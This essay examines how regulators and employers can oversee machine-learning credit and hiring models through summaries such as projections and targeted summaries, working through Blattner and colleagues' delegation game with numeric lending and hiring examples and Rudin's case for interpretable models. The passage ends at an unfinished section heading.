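# Designing model summaries and explanations for human oversight of AI systems

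## What the overseer sees and where the developer's aims differ

Many organisations answer for decisions that rest on a machine-learning model someone else built. An employer relies on a hiring manager's screening score. A financial regulator supervises banks whose models decide who gets a credit card, and an insurer pays for the tests that a hospital orders on the strength of a predicted risk. The party that must judge or constrain the model is the overseer, and the party that builds or deploys it is the developer. Research on how overseers can supervise developers takes its methods of describing models from computer science. From economics it takes the theory of delegation, in which a "principal" hands a task to an "agent" with aims of its own. (The agent in that theory is a person or a firm, not an AI system.)

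An overseer cannot read the model in full and would not choose the same model as the developer. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) includes both difficulties in a single economic model. A credit score may combine more than 500 variables through a long series of decision trees, so even a regulator who has every parameter has no practical way to understand them all. The developer may also refuse to share the parameters because they are a trade secret.

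Legal scholars have disputed how much of this is technical. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that firms often cite trade secrecy, or the risk that applicants will game the system, to avoid scrutiny of poor design. They recommend more disclosure. Blattner and colleagues assume that the overseer can learn only a little and ask how best to use it. The two positions are compatible, because a regulator who wins full disclosure still needs a shorter description to reason about.

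Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) point out in *Regulating Algorithms* that a lending model is a finished rule once trained, so a regulator can examine it before it is applied to anyone. This gives learned models an advantage over human judgement, because a regulator can't examine a loan officer's future decisions in the same way. Later outcomes are a poorer guide than the rule itself, since they reflect economic luck as well as the lender's choices.

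### Models and summaries

A learned model is a function f that takes a list of features x, such as the entries in a job application, and returns a score f(x), such as a prediction of how well the applicant would perform. The model's user usually makes a decision by comparing the score to a threshold. For example, a firm might interview every applicant who scores above it.

A summary is any description of the whole model that holds less information than the model. Formally, it is a map e that assigns a description e(f) to each function f. There are fewer possible descriptions than possible functions, so some functions must share a description. If e(f) and e(h) are equal, an overseer who sees only descriptions cannot tell f from h, so any rule she writes must permit both or forbid both. Blattner and colleagues call the map an "explainer", which is slightly misleading because it may explain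 very little.

Summaries in practice come in roughly four kinds, and *Explanations with a Purpose*, a 2023 set of slides by Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, lists most of them.

A *projection* is the linear formula in a few chosen variables that best approximates the model's outputs. The overseer, or someone she trusts, finds the coefficients b that minimize the average of (f(x) − b·z)², where f(x) is the model's score and z contains the chosen variables and a constant. Those coefficients are the summary. This is ordinary regression, except that it predicts the model's score instead of a real-world outcome. The average covers a particular population of people, so the same model can have different projections in different populations.

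A *feature attribution* is a set of numbers that divides a model's output among its input features. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a division rule from game theory. SHAP works on one prediction at a time, so an analyst who wants to summarize the whole model has to combine the numbers from many predictions, for instance by averaging their absolute values for each feature.

An overseer gets *answers at chosen inputs* by feeding the model her own cases and recording the scores. Gillis and colleagues contrast this with projection by comparing the model to a spreadsheet, where a projection covers a few columns (variables) and test cases cover a few rows (individuals). Rows are often easier to obtain. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the auditor was a language model, GPT-6 Astra, whose only tool was a calculator that sent inputs to a medical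 model and returned the predicted log-odds. It had no access to files or the network. The findings then depend on which inputs the auditor picks. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), the model's owner prepares a pool of candidate cases, to limit how much of the model leaks out, and the auditor selects from it. This also gives the developer some say over which rows the overseer sees.

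*Key statistics* are single figures such as an error rate or the difference between two groups' average scores. Cofone and Strandburg favour the error profile, which is the distribution of error rates across groups, because a firm can disclose it without revealing anything that helps applicants or competitors. If the profile is lopsided, they would put the burden on the firm to justify itself. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) also relies on evidence such as the size of the model's errors on data, but because its regulator sees only the service and not the parameters. Such figures are estimates, and they are rough when the auditor can make only a few queries. In one case study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), auditors estimated a classifier's fairness gap from 4 to 100 queries.

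A *local explanation* differs from all of these because it accounts for one decision and not for the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the output of a procedure that takes the model and a single point. The paper cites Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act as granting affected people a right to an explanation. Its test of whether such an explanation is informative also applies to summaries. The test is whether the explanation rules out any of the models that the developer might have built and that would give the person the same score. If all of those models would also have produced the same explanation, the person has learned nothing from it beyond the score.

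### Two hiring models with one summary

Blattner and colleagues illustrate the loss of information with a score for job applicants based on two yes/no features: whether the applicant has a college degree and whether their résumé has a gap. The numbers below are invented. Suppose that half of all applicants have a degree and that, with or without a degree, half have a gap.

| Applicant | Model A | Model B |
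|---|---|---|
| No degree, no gap | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| No degree, gap | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Degree, no gap | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Degree, gap | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Average without a degree** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| **Average with a degree** | **0.9** | **0.9** |

An employer who sees only the summary by degree gets 0.5 and 0.9 for both models. But if the employer interviews everyone who scores above 0.6, model A excludes all applicants without a degree, while model B excludes only those who also have a gap in their résumé.

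The algebra shows exactly what went missing. Code the degree as x₁ and the gap as x₂, each 0 or 1. Any model on these two features, however complicated its inner workings, has the form

f(x) = a + b(x₁ − ½) + c(x₂ − ½) + k(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½).

Here a is the overall average score, b the average effect of a degree, c the average effect of a gap, and k the amount by which a degree changes the effect of a gap. Model A has a = 0.7, b = 0.4, c = 0 and k = 0. Model B has a = 0.7, b = 0.4, c = −0.3 and k = 0.6. Projection onto the degree keeps a and b and drops c and k, so many other models have the same summary as A and B. For example, a model could give applicants without a degree 1.0 if they have no gap and 0.0 if they do, or 0.2 if they have no gap and 0.8 if they do.

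Other summaries can distinguish the two models. A single test case is enough if the applicant has a gap and no degree, because that applicant scores 0.5 under A and 0.2 under B. A regression on the gap would also show the difference. But an overseer who tests only graduates, or checks only the overall average (0.7 under both models), finds no difference. A local explanation can fail in the same way. If a graduate with a gap scores 0.9 and is told that the gap didn't affect the result, the explanation is true under both models. It rules out any model that marks graduates down for gaps, but it gives no information about applicants without degrees.

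Whether the loss matters depends on what the overseer cares about. Suppose the employer worries about women's chances. Suppose also that men and women apply in equal numbers at each level of education, and that gaps are equally common among male and female graduates. Among applicants without a degree, though, 70 per cent of the women have a gap and only 30 per cent of the men. Model A gives women and men without a degree the same average score, 0.5. Model B gives the women an average of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 and the men 0.62. Disparate impact is a difference between groups in average scores or decisions, whether or not the model uses group membership, so Model B has a disparate impact even though it has no access to gender.

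Gillis and colleagues make the same point with an example of three lending rules. A risky rule lends widely, a conservative rule lends only to safe borrowers, and an imprecise rule just adds noise. Lender and regulator both dislike the imprecise rule, but they disagree about the other two when a downturn is certain. The lender still prefers the risky rule, which then gives the regulator a utility of −1, compared with 2 under the conservative rule. A description based on overall similarity may group the risky and conservative rules together and separate only the imprecise one. The regulator can then detect the imprecise rule, which neither of them wants, but can't tell whether the lender is using the risky rule or the conservative one.

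### Where the two parties disagree

What a summary should reveal depends on what the parties want. Blattner and colleagues assume that the developer wants accurate predictions, meaning a small average of (y − f(x))², where y is the true outcome and f(x) is the prediction. Let d(x) be the average outcome among people with features x. The developer's error then splits into the average of (f(x) − d(x))² and a remainder that comes from differences in outcomes among people with the same features. The choice of f doesn't affect the remainder, so the developer's target function is d.

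Like the developer, the overseer wants a model close to some target, but her target may be a different function, w(x), and she may average the errors over a different population. Their disagreement is the difference between the models they would each choose.

**Different populations.** Statisticians call it *covariate shift* when two parties share a target function but care about different mixes of people. Blattner and colleagues describe a vendor that fits a diagnostic tool to its own sample of patients and sells it to a hospital with a different mix of patients. Patients with the same features face the same risk in both groups, but the hospital may see many more patients with heart conditions.

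This disagreement vanishes if the developer may use any function. The developer can then set the score for each kind of patient separately, and the best score for patients with features x is d(x), however many of them there are. Reweighting the population therefore changes how much each error counts but not which scores are best. This holds only if every kind of patient in the overseer's population also occurs in the developer's, since a vendor with no data on children, for example, has no reason to score them accurately.

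The vendor and the hospital disagree again if the model is restricted in what information it can use. Suppose that patients with high blood pressure have a disease risk of 0.2 without a heart condition and 0.6 with one. If the model can't use the heart condition, it must give all these patients the same score, and the best score is their average risk. That average is 0.3 in a vendor sample where a quarter of them have the heart condition, but 0.5 in a hospital where three quarters do. If the model can use the heart condition, the vendor and the hospital both want scores of 0.2 for patients without it and 0.6 for patients with it.

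The proof is sound, but it assumes the developer knows the true risks exactly. Blattner and colleagues explicitly set aside learning from limited data. When the vendor's sample has few heart patients, a learning algorithm will usually pull their estimated risk towards that of other patients, because this steadies the estimates and adds little to the average error in that sample. It adds far more to the average error at the hospital, which has many such patients.

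Statistical work on reweighting supports both points. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and Kanagawa (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, report that reweighting the training data to match the new population may be unnecessary when a flexible class of models contains the true function. When the class does not contain it, even flexible methods need the correction to find the best approximation for the new population. Consistent with the first finding, a simulation in *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) found that, over 200 repetitions with shifted inputs, a model rich enough to capture the true curve did as well without reweighting as with it. Demanding the correction may not solve the hospital's problem, however. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), a stronger correction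 can make the estimates more erratic when a few observations carry very large weights, as happens when a vendor has only a handful of heart patients. So a difference in populations can be harmless in theory and is probably a modest worry in practice, though it becomes more serious as data on the people the overseer cares about becomes scarcer.

**Different targets.** More flexibility does not help with a *model shift*, in which the parties care about the same people but want different scores for them. Blattner and colleagues give the example of a lender and a financial regulator. In good times, a home-equity credit line is a sign that a borrower will repay, but in a downturn it is a sign of trouble. The lender wants a score that predicts well on average across good times and downturns, while the regulator wants one that predicts well in a downturn. Suppose the credit line raises the chance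 of repayment by 0.10 in good times and lowers it by 0.20 in a downturn, and downturns come one year in five. The lender's target then adds 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 to the score for a credit line, while the regulator's target deducts 0.20. A better algorithm or a larger sample would only bring the lender's score closer to the lender's own target.

Cofone and Strandburg describe a broader source of the same problem. Nearly every decision system predicts a stand-in for what society wants, because the ideal criterion is hard to measure, and designers have reasons to pick a stand-in that is cheap or convenient. Their leading case is Amazon's experimental tool for screening CVs, which the company trained on its own hiring history. That history favoured men, so the tool in effect learned to reproduce past recruiters' choices, whereas the public interest lay in finding able candidates. This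 could happen without anyone intending it. Cofone and Strandburg also worry that designers will put too little effort into accuracy because outsiders cannot observe effort. Blattner and colleagues' economic model deals with such carelessness much less well than it deals with wrong aims, because it assumes that the developer always achieves its own aim.

The overseer may accept the developer's predictions as predictions and still object to their effect on the gap between groups. Blattner and colleagues call this a *distributional preference* and prove that it amounts to a model shift with a particular target.

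### The score an overseer wants when group gaps matter

The population consists of a majority and a minority group. The overseer minimises the developer's error plus a penalty of λ times the difference between the groups' average scores (majority minus minority). A larger λ means she would give up more accuracy for a smaller gap. The majority's share is g(x) among people with features x and ḡ in the whole population.

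The derivation first turns the two group averages into averages over everyone. The majority's average score equals the population average of f(x)·g(x)/ḡ, because each kind of person counts in proportion to how many majority members it contains. The minority's average score equals the population average of f(x)·(1 − g(x))/(1 − ḡ). Subtract, put both terms over a common denominator, and the gap between the groups becomes the population average of

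f(x) · (g(x) − ḡ) / (ḡ(1 − ḡ)).

The overseer's total loss is now one average over the population, so she can minimise it separately for each kind of person, just as in the case of the hospital. For people with features x she wants the score f(x) that makes

(f(x) − d(x))² + λ · f(x) · (g(x) − ḡ) / (ḡ(1 − ḡ))

as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to f(x) to zero gives 2(f(x) − d(x)) + λ(g(x) − ḡ)/(ḡ(1 − ḡ)) = 0, and hence her target:

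**w(x) = d(x) − λ / (2ḡ(1 − ḡ)) · (g(x) − ḡ).**

Completing the square shows that her loss equals (f(x) − w(x))² plus a term that does not involve f, so the preference counts as a model shift.

If λ = 0.08 and the majority makes up 80 per cent of the population, the factor in front is 0.08 / (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.25. Among people with a certain credit history the majority share is only 60 per cent, so g(x) − ḡ = −0.2, and the overseer wants their score to be 0.05 higher than the developer would set it. For a history with a majority share of 90 per cent, she wants it 0.025 lower. Where the share is exactly 80 per cent, the two agree. The adjustments average to zero over the whole population because g(x) averages to ḡ, so the overseer and the developer want the same average score.

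The formula does not use anyone's group as an input, so two people with the same features get the same adjustment whatever group they belong to. The target therefore makes sense even where the law forbids a lender to use race or sex. But the adjustment is also imprecise, because a majority applicant whose record resembles those of many minority applicants gains as much as they do.

Because the penalty is linear, an overseer with a large λ would go on rewarding the developer after the minority's average had overtaken the majority's. Blattner and colleagues defend the linear form as convenient for the theory and equivalent to a cap on the gap. They also name alternatives, including a squared penalty, which would penalize a gap in either direction, and measures that compare only people who are alike in some relevant respect. An overseer who adopted one of these alternatives would have a different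 target, and so a different disagreement with the developer.

To calculate the target in the hiring example, let the developer's preferred model be B, treat men as the majority group in the formula, and set λ = 0.25. Men are half of all applicants, so ḡ = 0.5 and the factor in front is 0.5. Among applicants without a degree, men make up 70 per cent of those without a gap and 30 per cent of those with one. The employer therefore wants to score applicants without a degree at 0.7 if they have no gap and 0.3 if they have one, where the developer sets 0.8 and 0.2. Both score graduates at 0.9. The employer's preferred model averages 0.5 for applicants without a degree and 0.9 for graduates, the same as the model she would get.

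## Constraining a complex model through its summary, or requiring a simple model

An employer who dictated the average scores by degree would change nothing, because her hiring manager's preferred model already has the averages she wants. She could instead dictate the average scores by résumé gap, or allow the manager to use only the degree. Blattner and colleagues use game theory to compare such options. They work out when an overseer does better by constraining the summary of a complex model than by requiring a simple model she can read in full.

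### The delegation game

Before the game starts, one rule sets which functions the developer may choose from, and another sets what kind of summary the overseer will see. The game then has two steps.

1. The overseer announces which summaries she will accept. She might require, for example, that a regression of the score on the degree give a coefficient of 0.4.
2. The developer learns from its training data and picks, from all the functions with an acceptable summary, the one it likes best.

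The overseer can only permit or forbid the developer's choices, not pay or fine the developer, as in the delegation theory that goes back to Bengt Holmström's 1984 work. Because she moves first, she has to predict what the developer will do with the freedom her rule leaves.

Blattner and colleagues make strong assumptions so that they can solve the game exactly. The developer minimises squared prediction error. The summary is a projection onto a few variables, none of which duplicates the others. The developer's permitted functions include every linear function of those variables and all sums and multiples of permitted functions. The overseer knows the distribution of the data, so she can calculate both the developer's target, d(x), and her own, w(x). Her loss is the average squared distance between the model and w(x).

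The overseer knows all this but still can't dictate the whole model, because she can't read the developer's model in full. Blattner and colleagues assume she has this knowledge to isolate the difficulty of reading the model from ordinary ignorance about the data.

### What each party controls

Any function f splits into its projection b·z, where z contains the chosen variables and a constant, and a remainder r(x), which is whatever the linear formula misses. The remainder is uncorrelated with every variable in z, as in any least-squares regression. Write b_d and r_d for the coefficients and remainder of the developer's target. The developer's loss, leaving out the part that no model can affect, is then

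average of (f(x) − d(x))² = average of (b·z − b_d·z)² + average of (r(x) − r_d(x))².

There is no cross term, because b·z − b_d·z is a linear formula in z and both remainders are uncorrelated with any such formula. The overseer's rule fixes b, and with it the first average. All the developer can do is make the second average as small as possible, which it does by choosing r = r_d. Hence Proposition 1: if the overseer demands the coefficients b_w, she gets

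**f(x) = b_w·z + (d(x) − b_d·z).**

The overseer's best demand is the projection of her own target w, so she controls the projected part completely. The developer has no reason to distort the remainder to make up for what it lost in the projected part, so it chooses the same remainder as it would have without any rule. It doesn't need to retrain, since it can add a linear correction to its preferred model.

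The correction can change scores that the two parties already agreed on. Suppose the employer requires the model's average scores to match those in her target, which are 0.8 for applicants without a résumé gap and 0.6 for those with one. The manager's model averages 0.85 and 0.55, so the manager subtracts 0.05 from the score of everyone without a gap and adds 0.05 to the score of everyone with one. Among applicants without a degree, scores move from 0.8 to 0.75 for those without a gap and from 0.2 to 0.25 for those with one, halfway to the 0.7 and 0.3 that the employer wants. But graduates, whom both parties wanted to score at 0.9, now get 0.85 without a gap and 0.95 with one. The rule is still worth having, because the average squared distance between the scores and her target falls from 0.005 to 0.0025.

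### When a simple model is better

The overseer's other option is to require a model simple enough to read in full. Blattner and colleagues take this to mean a linear formula in a few variables z₁, which need not be the variables z₂ she would use in a summary. Because she can see the whole formula, she can dictate every coefficient, which removes any conflict of aims. The remaining problem is the distance between her target and the best formula of that form.

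With a complex model and a constrained summary, her loss comes from the remainder, where the developer's choice replaces hers. The average squared difference between the two remainders is the part of the disagreement d(x) − w(x) that a linear formula in z₂ cannot capture. Comparing the two losses gives Theorem 1 for the case in which the parties care about the same people but have different targets. The complex model with a constrained summary is better for the overseer exactly when

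**min over b of ∫ (d(x) − w(x) − b·z₂)² dμ(x) < min over b of ∫ (w(x) − b·z₁)² dμ(x).**

Here μ is the distribution of features in the population, so each integral is an average over people. The left side is the error that remains when she approximates the disagreement as well as she can with the summary variables. The right side is the error that remains when she approximates her own target as well as she can with the simple model's variables. So she should allow complexity when the disagreement is easier to approximate than the target. (The published proof leaves the squares out of both integrals, though the theorem itself has them.)

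When z₁ and z₂ are the same variables, the choice between a simple and a complex model affects only the remainder. A simple model sets it to zero, and a complex model leaves it to the developer. The overseer's choice then depends on whether the developer's remainder is closer to the one she wants than zero is. It usually is if the developer uses a variable in the direction she would, but a little too strongly. If the developer uses the variable in the opposite direction, she would prefer a model that doesn't use it.

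The employer should not insist on a simple model. The best formula that uses only the degree gives 0.5 to applicants without one and 0.9 to applicants with one. It misses her target by 0.2 for every applicant without a degree, so its average squared error is 0.02, four times her loss if she imposes no rule. The manager exaggerates the effect of a gap among applicants without a degree, but the employer wants a gap to have some effect, and this formula gives it none.

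For an overseer who objects to a gap between groups, the disagreement is λ / (2ḡ(1 − ḡ)) times g(x) − ḡ, where g(x) is the majority's share among people with features x and ḡ is its share overall. The left side of the theorem is therefore the square of that factor times the error in predicting g(x) from the summary variables. Blattner and colleagues print the factor without the square, apparently by mistake, which makes complex models look worse than they are when the factor is below 1. In the earlier example with λ = 0.08 and a majority share of 80 per cent, the factor is 0.25 and its square is 0.0625. The variance of g(x) cannot exceed 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so her loss from the complex model is at most 0.01, even if the summary variables do not predict g(x) at all. A simple model is certain to do better only if its own loss is below that. Blattner and colleagues conclude that a wish for parity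 justifies a simplicity rule only if the wish is strong and the summary variables predict group membership poorly.

### A lending example in numbers

Take two yes/no features of loan applicants: x₁ is a past default and x₂ is a home-equity credit line. Half of all applicants have defaulted before, 30 per cent have a credit line, and the two features are independent. Every possible score has the form

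0.80 + b(x₁ − 0.5) + c(x₂ − 0.3) + k(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.3),

if both parties agree on the average of 0.80. The lender wants b = −0.20, c = +0.10 and k = 0.10. The regulator, who worries about a downturn, wants b = −0.20, c = −0.10 and k = 0.10. They disagree only about whether a credit line counts for an applicant or against.

The three terms after 0.80 each average to zero and are uncorrelated. To get the average squared distance between two scores, we can therefore multiply each term's variance by the squared difference between its two coefficients, then add the three results. The variances are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for x₁, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for x₂, and 0.25 × 0.21 = 0.0525 for the product.

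If the regulator imposes no rule, the coefficients on x₂ differ by 0.20, and her loss is 0.20² × 0.21 = 0.0084.

Suppose she constrains a summary on past default. Regressing the score on x₁ and a constant gives 0.80 and b, both of which the lender has already set to the values she wants. The lender keeps c and k, so her loss stays at 0.0084.

A simple model that uses only past default has b = −0.20. Omitting the effect of −0.10 that she wants for the credit line adds 0.10² × 0.21 = 0.0021 to her loss, and omitting the product term adds 0.10² × 0.0525 = 0.000525. Her total loss is 0.002625.

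If she constrains a summary on the credit line instead, she can demand c = −0.10. The lender keeps b and k, which they both agree on, so her loss is 0.

| Policy | b | c | k | Regulator's loss | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | −0.20 | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0084 | 0 |
| Complex model, summary on past default | −0.20 | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0084 | 0 |
| Simple model on past default | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.002625 | 0.002625 |
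| Simple model on credit line | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.010525 | 0.018925 |
| Complex model, summary on credit line | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0084 |

In this example, requiring the simple model based on past default works better than constraining a complex model through a badly chosen summary, but worse than constraining it through a well-chosen one. This suggests that an overseer who can't find a good summary may be right to require a simple model. Blattner and colleagues prove a separate theorem on which summary is best.

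The lender ranks the policies differently. It loses less when it must use a simple model based on past default than when it may use a complex model constrained through a summary on the credit line. The simple model ignores the credit line, whereas under the summary constraint the lender must count it as a bad sign. Allowing complexity therefore does not always benefit the developer, and a lender might choose a simple model to avoid a well-targeted constraint.

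The simple model's advantage over the summary on past default also depends on the size of the disagreement. The regulator prefers the complex model when 0.21 times the squared difference in c is below 0.002625, or when the difference is less than about 0.11. If the lender's coefficient on the credit line were 0 instead of +0.10, the regulator would do better to let the lender use a complex model under the uninformative summary.

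In their 2023 slides, Blattner and colleagues work through all of these policies algebraically, except the simple model on the credit line. In their version, the lender and regulator also disagree about the overall level of risk. This makes a summary on past default somewhat useful, because the regulator can use its constant term to correct that level. For instance, if the lender's average score were 0.05 too high, the regulator's loss without a rule would be 0.0084 + 0.0025 = 0.0109, and the summary would bring it back to 0.0084.

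### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models people can understand instead of explaining complex ones afterwards. Much of her argument is that simplicity usually sacrifices little accuracy. When the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or number of past offences, she finds that simple and complex methods often predict about equally well. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. Rudin had not come across a high-stakes application that needed a black box, although she allows that there may be some.

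If she is right, the right side of the theorem's inequality is often close to zero, and a simple model is then hard to beat regardless of what the developer wants. But her evidence is about how well simple models predict outcomes, while the inequality depends on how well they approximate the overseer's target. A simple model that predicts outcomes well can still approximate that target poorly. For example, a regulator who wants to raise the scores of people whose credit histories are common in a minority group may need a complicated function to do it, even if a model with three rules predicts repayment well.

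Blattner and colleagues argue against calls for simplicity, saying that full transparency aligns the developer's choices but sacrifices too much. They think it is worthwhile only when the disagreement between developer and overseer is at least comparable in size and complexity to the overseer's target. Their credit data partly support both sides. A linear model on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to the 0.0934 of boosted trees, but a linear model on five variables had an error of 0.1103. Using a simpler algorithm therefore raised the error much less than dropping most of the variables did. But the 518-variable linear model is of little help to an overseer, since she can't take in a formula that long either.

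Blattner and colleagues also define a simple model much more narrowly than Rudin does. She includes lists of rules, sums of separate curves for each variable, and models in which a score can only rise as some variable rises. In the lending example, a table of four scores would be readable, and a regulator who could dictate it would get exactly what she wants. Blattner and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the regulator can follow only one of the two variables. Their theorem allows several variables but still requires a linear formula. With a few well-chosen variables, an interpretable model that allows interactions could do better than the linear formula they use to represent such models.

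The game also leaves out what Rudin considers the main practical benefit of interpretability. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. A developer in the game already knows the distribution of the data, so has nothing to correct. Complexity can also cause harm when a model is used. If clerks make a mistake in 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 independent entries has about a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. A judge who can't see how COMPAS works may also not realise that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

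Rudin's best-known objection to explanations is that they must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. This is much less of a problem for constrained summaries. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, and she would call such a regression a "summary of predictions", not an explanation. A projection is also a summary of predictions. A regulator can constrain the difference in scores between groups without knowing how the model produces it, but would need another method to find out whether the model uses race.

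Cofone and Strandburg conclude on legal grounds that firms can disclose something meaningful even about technically inscrutable algorithms, so inscrutability alone is a weak reason for a ban. But a 2021 experiment with credit data by Blattner and colleagues gives some support to requiring simple models, because a neural network gave a lender more room than a logistic regression to depart from the regulator's wishes. Gillis and colleagues point out that a simplicity rule is also easy to enforce, since a regulator only has to check that the model belongs to a fixed set of simple functions, while a rule that depends on the training data may require her to examine that data and a complicated training process. An overseer could in principle combine both tools by constraining the summary of a moderately complex model, though Blattner and colleagues doubt that this is realistic.

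A general rule for or against requiring simple models seems hard to justify. If a short list of rules comes close to what the overseer wants, she should probably require it, because she then doesn't have to choose a summary and gets the practical benefits that Rudin describes. But people who would forbid a complex model should have to justify doing so when the best readable model is clearly worse, as it is with five variables in the credit data.

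### If the overseer does not know the data

An overseer who doesn't know the distribution of the data has another reason to allow complex models. In a 2021 version of their paper, Blattner and colleagues assume that the overseer writes her rules before she knows how features relate to outcomes, and that she doesn't know which developers have aims different from hers. The developer sees training data before choosing a model. A simple model fixed in advance removes the developer's bias but can't adapt to the training data. They show that limiting developers to simple models is inefficient as long as the bias is small relative to the uncertainty.

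In the lending example, suppose the regulator's preferred coefficient on the credit line averages −0.10 but varies with the data, with standard deviation s. The lender sees the data and chooses a coefficient 0.20 higher than the regulator would want given the same data. Under the summary on past default, the regulator's expected loss is still 0.0084, because the lender's bias is the same in every case. Under the simple model on past default, it is 0.002625 + 0.21s², because the model leaves out an effect that may turn out to be large. The losses are equal when s is about 0.17. Above that, even the badly chosen summary has a lower expected loss than the simple model.

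Uncertainty also weakens the well-chosen summary. If the regulator demands a coefficient of −0.10 in advance, her own mistakes cause an average loss of 0.21s². This is always less than under the simple model, but once s exceeds 0.20 she would do better imposing no rule and accepting the lender's bias. The rules of the game also let her accept a range of summaries. Since this lender always errs upward, she could set only a ceiling on the coefficient, which would still let the lender mark credit lines down further when the data justify it.

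Setting the rules later may solve more of the problem. Gillis and colleagues argue that rules that apply after training and before deployment are less rigid, because the regulator can base them on the data the firm actually used. If the regulator has the resources to compute the acceptable coefficients from the training data, and trusts that data, she is in nearly the same position as in the known-data game.

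### If decisions are yes or no

A lender usually cares about who gets a loan more than about the scores themselves. Blattner and colleagues expect similar results when the overseer applies their approach directly to decisions, with the cost of simplicity depending on cases near the threshold, but they don't prove it. Trying thresholds on the lending example shows how much can change. The scores from the coefficients above are:

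| Applicant | Share of applicants | Lender's choice | Regulator's target | Simple model on past default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No default, no credit line | 35% | 0.885 | 0.945 | 0.90 |
| No default, credit line | 15% | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.90 |
| Default, no credit line | 35% | 0.655 | 0.715 | 0.70 |
| Default, credit line | 15% | 0.805 | 0.665 | 0.70 |

If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.75, the simple model produces exactly the decisions the regulator wants, approving applicants without a default and refusing the rest. At a threshold of 0.85, it produces exactly the decisions the lender prefers, approving people with a credit line whom the regulator would refuse. The model's average squared error is the same in both cases, so a simple model with an acceptable average error can be ideal or useless to the regulator, depending on the threshold.

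The well chosen summary also loses its guarantee if the lender cares only about approvals. Suppose the approval threshold is 0.70 and the regulator requires her preferred average scores of 0.83 for applicants without a credit line and 0.73 for those with one. The lender can give people with a credit line 0.75 if they have never defaulted and 0.71 if they have, which averages 0.73 and gets them all approved. It can give people without a credit line 0.97 if they have never defaulted and 0.69 if they have, which averages 0.83 and excludes those with a default. The lender meets both requirements while making the same decisions it wanted to make anyway. Proposition 1 rules this out only because it assumes that the developer minimises squared error, which increases when a score moves away from its best prediction even if no decision changes.

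The regulator can close this gap by summarizing decisions instead of scores. At the threshold of 0.70, she wants loans for everyone without a credit line and for half of those with one. If she requires those approval rates, the lender has to approve everyone in the first group. In the second group, it approves the half it considers safest, which are the people without a past default, the same people she would have chosen.

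## Choosing a summary aimed at the disagreement

In the lending example, a summary on the credit line gave the regulator everything she wanted, while one on past default gave her nothing. The choice was easy because there were only two features and she knew which one she and the lender disagreed about. A real credit score may use hundreds of variables, and she can follow perhaps five of them. Blattner and colleagues compare two rules for picking a fixed number of variables, k.

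### Two rules for choosing the variables

A *general-purpose summary* uses the k variables that best approximate the model itself. With d(x) again the developer's preferred model and w(x) the overseer's, the rule picks the variables with the smallest value of

min over b of ∫ (d(x) − b·z)² dμ(x).

Many existing explanation tools have roughly this aim. A *targeted summary* uses the k variables that best approximate the disagreement, which means the smallest value of

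**min over b of ∫ (d(x) − w(x) − b·z)² dμ(x).**

Theorem 2 applies when the parties care about the same people but have different targets, and the developer may use any function. Under those conditions, no other set of k variables gives the overseer a lower loss than the targeted summary.

The proof is short. By Proposition 1, the developer keeps its own remainder whatever coefficients the overseer demands, so its model differs from her target by

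f(x) − w(x) = (d(x) − w(x)) − (b_d − b_w)·z.

The coefficients b_d and b_w come from projecting d and w, so b_d − b_w comes from projecting d − w. Her loss is therefore the average square of the part of the disagreement that the chosen variables fail to approximate. It doesn't depend on how well those variables approximate the model.

In the lending example, the two rules choose different summaries. Past default contributes 0.20² × 0.25 = 0.01 to the variance of the lender's preferred score, the credit line contributes 0.10² × 0.21 = 0.0021, and their product contributes 0.000525. A summary on past default captures about 79 per cent of the total and a summary on the credit line about 17 per cent, so an analyst who wanted to describe the score would choose past default. But the parties agree completely about past default, so only the summary on the credit line helps the regulator, even though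 it captures less of the variance.

A general-purpose summary protects the overseer if it misses very little. Suppose the variables miss an average squared amount e of the developer's preferred model and the same amount of the overseer's. Her loss is then at most 4e, and it reaches that bound when the two missed parts are exact opposites. In the lending example, past default misses 0.002625 of each party's preferred score, so the bound is 0.0105, not far above the actual loss of 0.0084. If a summary missed only 0.0001 of each, she would have little reason to care how anyone chose the variables.

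The two rules also coincide when the overseer thinks the developer's scores are too spread out and wants every score moved the same fraction of the way towards the average. In that case d − w is proportional to d minus its average, so the variables that best approximate the model also best approximate the disagreement. A general-purpose summary is therefore the right choice for a particular kind of overseer, one who expects to disagree most about whatever moves the score most.

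### Gaps between groups

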